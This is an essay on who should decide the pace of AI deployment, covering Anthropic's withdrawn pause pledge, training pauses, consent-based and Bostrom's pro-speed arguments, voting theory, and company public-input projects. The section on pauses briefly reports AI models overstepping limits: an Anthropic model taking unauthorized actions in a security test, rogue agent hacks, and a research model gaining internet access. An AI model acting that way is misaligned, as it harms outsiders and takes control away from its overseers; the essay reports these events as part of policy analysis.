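Anthropic once made a stronger commitment than any in Amodei's essays. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules dating from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level before it had adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

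Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It promises to follow the stricter measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

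Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had become dangerous enough to require new safeguards, and the federal government had shown little interest in AI safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The announcement cites the research organization RAND, which considers the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible."

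This is how a company that raced reluctantly would behave. In the two-company game, going slow alone scores 1, the worst result, and a company can avoid that by promising to go slow only if the other does. But a company eager to race could safely make the same promise if it expected its rivals never to agree. The point about impossible safeguards is also a poor reason to drop the pledge, since Anthropic had made it for exactly the case in which safeguards weren't ready. The company admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the pledge before keeping it had become a disadvantage.

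Voluntary safety promises by AI companies are not worthless, but they are easy to change. Anthropic credits its old Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to develop filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it put in place in May 2025. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026.

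### Pauses, delays and outside evaluators

Both leading companies have paused some of their training since then. OpenAI did so for two weeks in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then revealed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. One of its models had taken unauthorized actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company again paused some training, as well as evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

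These pauses were a real sacrifice. Anthropic's Fable releases have been about 77 days apart, so a pause of several weeks takes up a large part of the time between models. The company had also moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April. In September, OpenAI delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards, which suggests that it cares about more than launching first.

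But each pause followed an accident or a breach of the company's own controls, and even a company that wanted speed would stop to fix a system that was attacking outsiders. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which gave them another reason to look responsible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." Anthropic likewise said that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible.

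Embedded evaluators could help with verification. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outsiders who have employee-level access, as he promised in September. The company takes a risk by letting them in, because they may find embarrassing problems. But they don't slow it down, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about eight weeks after the essay. This is consistent with what Amodei wrote, since he had said that progress would "still seem fast," so the essay can't be tested by whether Anthropic keeps releasing models.

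The main benefit of evaluators is that they could help companies slow down together. In the repeated version of the two-company game, companies can do this only if they notice cheating quickly. Evaluators at every company could confirm that nobody was secretly training a faster model, and they could do so without telling rivals how capable each company's models were. Companies would then get the information that helps them cooperate, with less of the information that makes them reckless in Armstrong's model.

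Individual employees sometimes give up more than their companies do. Days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Resigning is stronger evidence of sincere concern than signing a letter that the employer has endorsed. But one resignation is weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. They may share his concern and think they can do more from inside.

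### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, critics publicly challenged Anthropic's sincerity in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. They called it "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers also cited the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

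The number of signatures is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they can't all have the same complaint about its pace. The charge that Anthropic is racing has better support, because the company's own plan for investors relies on using AI to build better AI, and Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

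In his November essay, Amodei's general answer to such criticism is that Anthropic makes AI less risky than it would otherwise be by pulling rivals toward safer practices, which he calls the Race to the Top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in that practice. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

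Outsiders can't check the first claim directly, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The promise to stop is also hard to test, because it depends on Anthropic's own judgment. The promise to match its rivals' restraint is easier to test. If OpenAI and Google adopted the stricter safeguards on Anthropic's list and let evaluators confirm it, Anthropic would have to follow or break its word. A rival that doubts Anthropic's sincerity could run this test, but it would first have to risk slowing down alone.

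## Should public preferences decide the pace?

Even if developers are going faster than most people want, it doesn't follow that they ought to slow down, because companies are often entitled to do things that most people dislike. The usual argument for slowing down AI is that people may risk their own lives but need permission to risk anyone else's.

### The argument from consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that is starting to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to OpenAI's Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, though in Altman's case nobody knows the odds, and both the benefits and the possible losses are far larger. The driver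 also asked his passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

The argument has four steps.

1. Rapid deployment of AI imposes serious risks on people who have not agreed to them.
2. Such risks need authorization by a process that those people can accept.
3. No such process has authorized the present pace.
4. The present pace therefore lacks legitimacy.

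Even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that AI is moving too fast. An acceptable process could approve the present pace, just as a family with a dying child in the car might tell the driver to take a dangerous risk.

The first step depends on what counts as a serious risk. Every activity puts strangers in some danger, and Häggström grants that even crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2 percent, because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49 percent.

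No one has measured the risk of releasing a model, so someone who considers it negligible can reject the first step. Frontier developers can't easily do so. Anthropic warns its investors of existential risks, and Amodei wants a slower pace because he takes the dangers seriously.

The second step is more controversial. A surgeon needs each patient's consent, but if a company needed consent from everyone its project affected, one person could stop it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström accepts this and asks for collective consent through democratic elections instead. People who lose a fair vote on a new airport haven't agreed to the noise, but they have had the same say as everyone else and can try again at the next election.

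Defenders of the present pace can reply that nobody held a referendum on the railway or electricity, and that a majority in 1830 might well have rejected the railway. But legislatures could regulate trains after the first accidents, and no train could have killed everyone. Häggström's closest precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Three Manhattan Project physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable." The project went ahead anyway. Anyone who thinks the physicists should have needed approval from outside the project accepts something like the second step for risks of that size.

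One objection to the third step is that AI companies obey the laws of elected legislatures, and that Americans elected President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. But people voted for him for many reasons, and the companies' models could harm people in other countries, who had no vote. Häggström thinks authorization would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. Few policies on any subject would meet that standard. A lower standard would require only that an elected government consider the pace and knowingly leave it alone, and Trump's supporters could say that he has done so. The third step is therefore debatable for Americans and much stronger for people in other countries.

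### "Strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence turned the argument into a political demand by making strong public buy-in and scientific consensus on safety conditions for lifting its proposed ban. Soon afterward, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

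Requiring public buy-in matters because scientists could agree that a system is safe while most people still didn't want it, perhaps because it would take their jobs. The statement also changes the default by barring anyone from building superintelligence if the public can't decide, whereas the argument from consent requires an acceptable process to choose the pace.

Defaulting to a ban needs its own justification, because a ban would also bind people who never agreed to it. Supporters can argue that a government can lift a ban, while extinction is irreversible. That is a good reason to err on the side of waiting, although lifting the ban later would not help patients who died while it was in force.

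The signatories didn't define how much public support would count as strong, or which public they meant. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, 17 percent of Americans said that developers should never build even expert-level AI, so proof of safety alone could raise support to at most 83 percent. A two-thirds threshold might be reachable, but a 90 percent threshold would amount to a permanent ban unless some of that 17 percent changed their minds.

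### Does the public know enough?

Technical expertise is more useful for estimating the risks of AI than for deciding whether they are worth taking. Critics of the argument from consent can say that ordinary people know too little about AI to judge how fast it should advance, but heart patients make a similar kind of judgment without knowing how to operate. The surgeon estimates the chances, and the patient decides whether they are good enough. Specialists are the right people to ask how likely a model is to escape control, but a computer science degree is much less help in deciding whether a 2 percent chance of disaster is worth ten years of faster medical progress. An essay from Publix, a Berlin center for journalism, similarly argues that good collective decisions about AI need more than technical expertise, and that people should resist attempts to present companies' choices as purely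 technical.

A patient's consent counts only if the doctor has explained the operation. By the same standard, if people know too little to authorize the current pace of AI deployment, their poll answers can't authorize a slower one either.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimacy, and that participation overlaps with what existing institutions do. He also argues that it takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices, and that it is morally shortsighted, which creates new moral problems. Finally, he considers it the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

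The second step of the argument from consent fails if AI needs no special legitimacy. One could say that states need legitimacy because they force people to obey, while a company that releases a chatbot forces nobody to use it. This is a good defense of a program that drafts emails, but a poor one of a model that could harm people who have never used it.

The point about resources is more persuasive. People working two jobs rarely have a free weekend to discuss AI, so participation can give more influence to people who already have plenty. But Himmelreich still wants the administrative and executive parts of government to become more democratic, and he doesn't conclude that companies should decide alone. He writes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how." His objections count against putting every release to a vote, but not against a regulator that answers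 to elected officials. Such a regulator could also satisfy the second step. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rejects eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions.

### Bostrom's case for speed

The most detailed argument that delay leads to more deaths comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths.

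Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and judges outcomes by how long and how well they live. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 more years on average. If it works, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the probability of disaster. Launching superintelligence immediately then gives people more years on average than never launching it if

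(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

People who care only about their expected years of life should therefore accept a 97 percent chance of dying. Longer lives also raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model of growth and extinction, but by much less.

Bostrom's limit depends on the 1,400-year figure, but it stays high even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering those years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged. Success would then be worth 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years on average, and the limit would still be 77 percent. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

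He also considers how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk every year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

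The falls in risk are relative, so in the middle row a risk of 20 percent becomes 18 percent after a year. By Bostrom's formula, people in that row should launch once the risk reaches about 18.6 percent. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. About 2 percent of people would therefore lose their chance of a very long life by waiting, which cancels the gain from the lower risk. Bostrom's delays are often short because people in his model stop waiting while the risk is still high, in this case about nine times Aaronson's limit.

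Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that an earlier pause could move work to less cooperative countries or to the military, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate and make the eventual advance more explosive. A short pause could also become a permanent ban. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

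### One operation, eight billion patients

Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people care about. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. He adds that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner makes the decision and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom replies that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help inform it.

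This reply concedes a lot to the argument from consent. Unlike patients considering surgery, people also can't each decide for themselves whether to take the risk of superintelligence. An 85-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a 20 percent risk and a healthy 20-year-old might refuse, but the same decision would apply to both. Bostrom recognizes this conflict. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to hurry. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, poorer Americans were much less likely than rich ones to be very excited about AI. They may misjudge their own interests, which Bostrom allows for, or they may doubt that they would ever benefit.

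Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, which he says suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset." He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to overrule them. He asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage developers such as Amodei. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized the paper in *Import AI 445*, so it has at least reached that company.

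The simple version of the calculation can also favor a launch that is certain to kill most people. Bostrom notes that the probability of disaster can stand for the share of humanity that dies. If 100 people have 40 years left each, a launch that kills 97 of them and gives the other three 1,400 years each raises the total from 4,000 years to 4,200, so it counts as an improvement. Almost anyone would call it mass murder, partly because the 97 never agreed to it. Bostrom's calculation is good evidence that delay could harm a great many people, but it doesn't settle what developers are entitled to do to others.

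### Whose preferences count?

Häggström wants the agreement of most of the world, but American polls represent only about 4 percent of the world's population. Deciding who gets to take part in a decision is what political theorists call the boundary problem. A common answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, which means everyone on Earth if the decision risks a global catastrophe.

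Counting people outside the United States would make public support for a slowdown less certain, because people in many other countries worry less about AI than Americans do, and pollsters have rarely asked them about its pace. The US government has good reason to put its own voters first, but the argument that people should consent to the risks of AI applies equally to people in other countries, so an American vote would authorize the risk only for Americans.

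A catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing, but Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. He notes that including them led him to a very different conclusion in his 2003 paper: even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Whether a delay would save lives overall depends heavily on whether future people count. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would prevent every death, roughly 62 million people would die because of a one-year delay. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 62 million in 8 billion, or about 1 in 130. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If they count equally, a reduction of about 1 in 160 million is enough.

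A planner who took these figures literally could justify almost any delay, whatever living voters wanted, or any acceleration that seemed to make extinction slightly less likely. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen examines whether such large stakes oblige people to choose what is best for the far future. Häggström has some sympathy for the view that they do, but now considers it an impractical detour because AI might kill people alive today.

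Leaving the future out also affects how developers should judge their own choices. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. So an executive who sincerely wants to live could still take risks that are too high for everyone else.

### Adding preferences up

Once it is clear whose preferences count, turning them into a decision is fairly easy if speed is the only question. Suppose five voters want speeds of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 on the scale from 0 to 10, and each likes a speed less the further it is from their favorite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median, 4, then beats every other speed in a head-to-head vote, because the voters at 1, 3 and 4 prefer it to anything faster and the voters at 4, 7 and 9 prefer it to anything slower.

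An extreme voter has little influence on this result. If the voter at 9 switched to 10, the average would rise from 4.8 to 5, but the median would still be 4. How strongly voters feel also makes no difference. The result would still be 4 even if the voter at 9 were dying of a disease that faster AI could cure and the voters at 3 and 4 would hardly notice a change from 4 to 5.

Some people's preferences may have more than one peak. A voter might most want a speed of 9, to beat China, but prefer 2 over 6 because at 6 the country would face much of the danger and still lose the race.

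Voting becomes harder still when people choose speed and direction together. Suppose three voters rank three plans for AI.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Fast, medicine first | Fast, automation first | Slow, assistants first |
| Bookkeeper | Slow, assistants first | Fast, medicine first | Fast, automation first |
| Business owner | Fast, automation first | Slow, assistants first | Fast, medicine first |

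The patient wants cures and expects any fast plan to produce some. The bookkeeper wants to keep her job. The business owner wants cheaper office work and has little use for medical AI.

The patient and the bookkeeper prefer medicine to automation. The patient and the owner prefer automation to assistants. The bookkeeper and the owner prefer assistants to medicine. Each plan loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so none is the majority's choice. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

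Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner, because the plan left out of the first vote always wins the second. For example, if the first vote is between medicine and automation, medicine wins and then loses to assistants. A pollster who compared only two of the plans could likewise find a majority for any of the three by choosing the right opponent.

A plan that most people rank first will win every vote, so cycles don't always occur. A vote on speed alone would also avoid this cycle, but it would force the business owner to choose a speed when her preference depends on what the AI is used for. She prefers the fast plan to the slow one if the fast plan automates offices, but not if it is for medical research.

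### Following opinion, or giving people a say

Cycles are one reason to doubt that democracy means finding out what most people want and doing it. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Saetra et al., 2022) criticizes researchers who used the word "democratic" for an AI system that designs economic rules a majority prefers. It argues that democracy is more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* also rejects the idea that the majority holds the true values and may push everyone else to live by them.

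The alternative is to give people a fair say. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that democracy is valuable because it is a fair, free and equal way of deciding matters of public concern. Widespread access to AI is no substitute, because a developer could give everyone a free chatbot and still decide alone how fast to build the next one.

If the public's preferences should decide the pace, an American developer should slow down now, because the median American wants AI to go more slowly. It should also support a rule that slows its rivals, since people mostly care about the speed of the whole industry. It would need better surveys than those available, but it would not have to hold a vote.

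If developers instead owe people a fair say, they have to leave the decision open, though they don't have to match any poll. They should not take irreversible steps, such as building a superintelligence, before a legitimate process has approved them. They may argue for speed in public, but they shouldn't spend money to keep the question off the political agenda. They also have to tell the public what it needs to know. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about its pace, which would be hard to defend on this view unless the details would help its competitors.

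The developer must also accept an answer it dislikes. If a cautious company quietly set its pace at 4 because its executives had read the polls, it would be following public opinion but still making the decision for everyone. A company that set its pace at 9 after a well-informed public had voted for 9 would be doing what both views require.

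## Can companies bring public views into their own decisions?

Since 2023, several AI developers have collected votes, run surveys and paid for organized discussions among strangers. Nearly all of these were about how a model should behave, such as whether it should sound human or take sides in politics. Such exercises could narrow the gap between the pace of deployment people want and the pace they get only if they could change release dates, capability targets or spending plans.

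### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model compare possible answers against a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. Its staff wrote the original list. In 2023, according to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public influence over technology, gathered 1,000 American adults to draft another. The participants roughly matched the country's population in age, income and region. The two organizations called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI.

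Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and can add their own. They wrote more than 1,100 statements about the rules a chatbot should follow and cast about 38,000 votes. Software then sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, so a group of 200 people would count as much as a group of 800.

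| Invented statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| The AI should never discuss religion | 100% | 50% | 90% | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

An ordinary vote would put the statement about religion first. Polis puts it second, because half of the smaller group disagrees.

The researchers removed irrelevant statements, merged similar ones, and rewrote those with high scores as instructions for comparing answers. A wish for accessible AI, for example, became an instruction to choose the answer most accessible to people with disabilities. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, though the public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did about equally well on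 tests of language and math, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

Anthropic later made a small change based on the exercise, adding one principle, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The scoring favors uncontroversial principles, because a statement that splits the two groups can't score well. Participants were also choosing rules for a chatbot, so a request to delay the next Claude by a year would have been off topic.

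### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winning team used a language model to write a short list of statements that would represent a population's views in proportion. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. It later set up a team to continue the work and ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an early 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

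OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

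The 80 percent is hard to interpret. If it counts how often a person and the model rank two responses in the same order, guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences before the study. The model may have agreed with people because of that training, even where the Spec is vague.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that participants had not seen, such as large-scale political manipulation under a more permissive rule. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority, so the public has the least influence over the most important ones.

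### Opinion before and after discussion

A deliberative poll is a better way to learn what people want after they have thought about an issue. Organizers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI with support from companies.

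*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in Meta's first forum on AI, the opinions of AI users and non-users generally differed less after discussion. This suggests that some of the gap between users and the wider public comes from unfamiliarity. A second forum had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of another 1,033 people answered both the initial and final surveys without any discussion (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). The control group helps separate the effect of discussion from the effect of events in the news. For example, if support for a proposal rose from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 44 percent in the control group, the discussion would account for about 11 of the 15 points.

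In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and paying for a trip. The lab's announcement, *People Shaping AI*, reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part and that Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft backed the forum. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In discussion, they were open to these uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. The announcement doesn't give the number of people who changed their minds. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

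Meta does not name any product it changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the discussions underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six backers.

The sponsors also influenced what people discussed. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that participants would consider questions the industry was already asking as it developed agents. Deliberative forums can handle harder subjects. For the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI that makes decisions about people, including the legal responsibilities of developers. A forum could just as easily discuss how long a company should wait between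 model releases, if a sponsor were willing to ask.

### Asking more people, or their agents

The Collective Intelligence Project reaches far more people through its Global Dialogues, which combine surveys with online deliberation. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. People in many cultures wanted transparency and some recourse when AI makes a mistake. Fifty-eight percent also agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives.

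The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere and several governments used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also runs Weval, which turns public priorities into tests for AI models, and says these tests influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025. This is the strongest claim that any of these projects makes about pace, but the organization doesn't name a release that a developer rescheduled. Weval could have more effect on direction than on pace. Developers compete over published scores, so a test based on what people want could become a target, like the Remote Labor Index.

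Google DeepMind has tried having AI agents deliberate for people who lack the time. In Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities by joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, but sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation.

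The team also ran almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the agent's person wanted. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent but the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the match would be 100 − 20 = 80 percent. Agents got closer matches when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. People who worked this out could gain more influence than those who didn't, but if everyone did, the discussions would only become longer and less cooperative.

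No real money depended on the result, but the study is unusual in having people consider a spending plan, and most of them seem to have managed it.

### What 1,500 people want from a chatbot

All these methods have to combine the wishes of people who disagree. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines how much people disagree, using PRISM, a late-2023 survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should always behave, and the researchers sorted the answers by the values they mentioned.

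Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent of participants. No other value reached a quarter. But those who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A model could not satisfy all of them with one answer about a disputed medical claim.

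People were more openly divided about whether AI should seem human. Of the 207 who took a clear side, 131 wanted it to and 76 (37 percent) did not. On guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse some requests, 106 people were in favor and 38 were opposed, often because they saw guardrails as censorship. In the usual training method, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train one model to produce what these raters tend to choose. That model could end up sounding human to everyone, including people who don't want it to.

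Choices between answers can also mislead developers about what people value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 responses that made factual claims, of which 9 contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. People who ask for truthful answers may therefore train a model to be less truthful, because they can't always tell which answer is accurate.

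The percentages are rough. Participants wrote about 40 words each, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want, but developers may already know that people want truthful models and not yet be able to build them.

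One proposal is for companies to adapt models to people with different values. This could resolve much of the disagreement over how models behave, because one person can have a warm chatbot and another a formal one. It would not reduce disagreement over the pace of deployment, because someone who wants a speed of 3 and someone who wants 9 have to live with the same speed.

### Does serving the user serve the public?

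OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is founded on faithfulness to what people intend. Models should also limit harm, be honest and open about what they do, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. Other members of the public have no role in this chain of command, but Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the new version.

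In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains why it puts users ahead of the public. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to "pursue autonomously," and that a model that obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society would impose OpenAI's morality on everyone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and breaks the rules if it insists on an ethical justification first.

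The tobacco plan conflicts only mildly with public preferences, since many people who dislike smoking accept that selling cigarettes is legal. The conflict is sharper when an engineer at a frontier developer asks GPT to help halve the time it takes to train the next model. The request is lawful and its purpose is clear, so a faithful model helps, even though nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is already developing too fast. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this kind of help.

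That doesn't mean GPT should refuse. It would have to decide for itself what the public wants, which the polls don't settle, and the engineer could turn to another model. The new Spec also warns against a model substituting its own guesses for people's decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model may help someone reconsider an angry email, but must not treat its guess about what they will decide as their decision. OpenAI is probably right about this. But then OpenAI's staff, who write the boundaries, have to set the limits on what users can do to other people.

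Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also changed its principle on controlling side effects so that users can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice, because users could already authorize many side effects and the firmer safety rules still apply. But side effects often fall on people outside the conversation, who cannot override the principle themselves.

### Who appoints the directors?

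Executives and the directors who hire them decide the pace of deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the company's mission against the interests of stockholders and affected people. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a bookkeeper who loses her job to Claude can't, even though the directors must weigh her interests. Stockholders who sue generally need to hold 2 percent of the shares between them, or $2 million worth in a large listed company.

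Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give the public benefit more weight. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority of the board. The Trust can't itself veto a model, but directors it elected could delay one or replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

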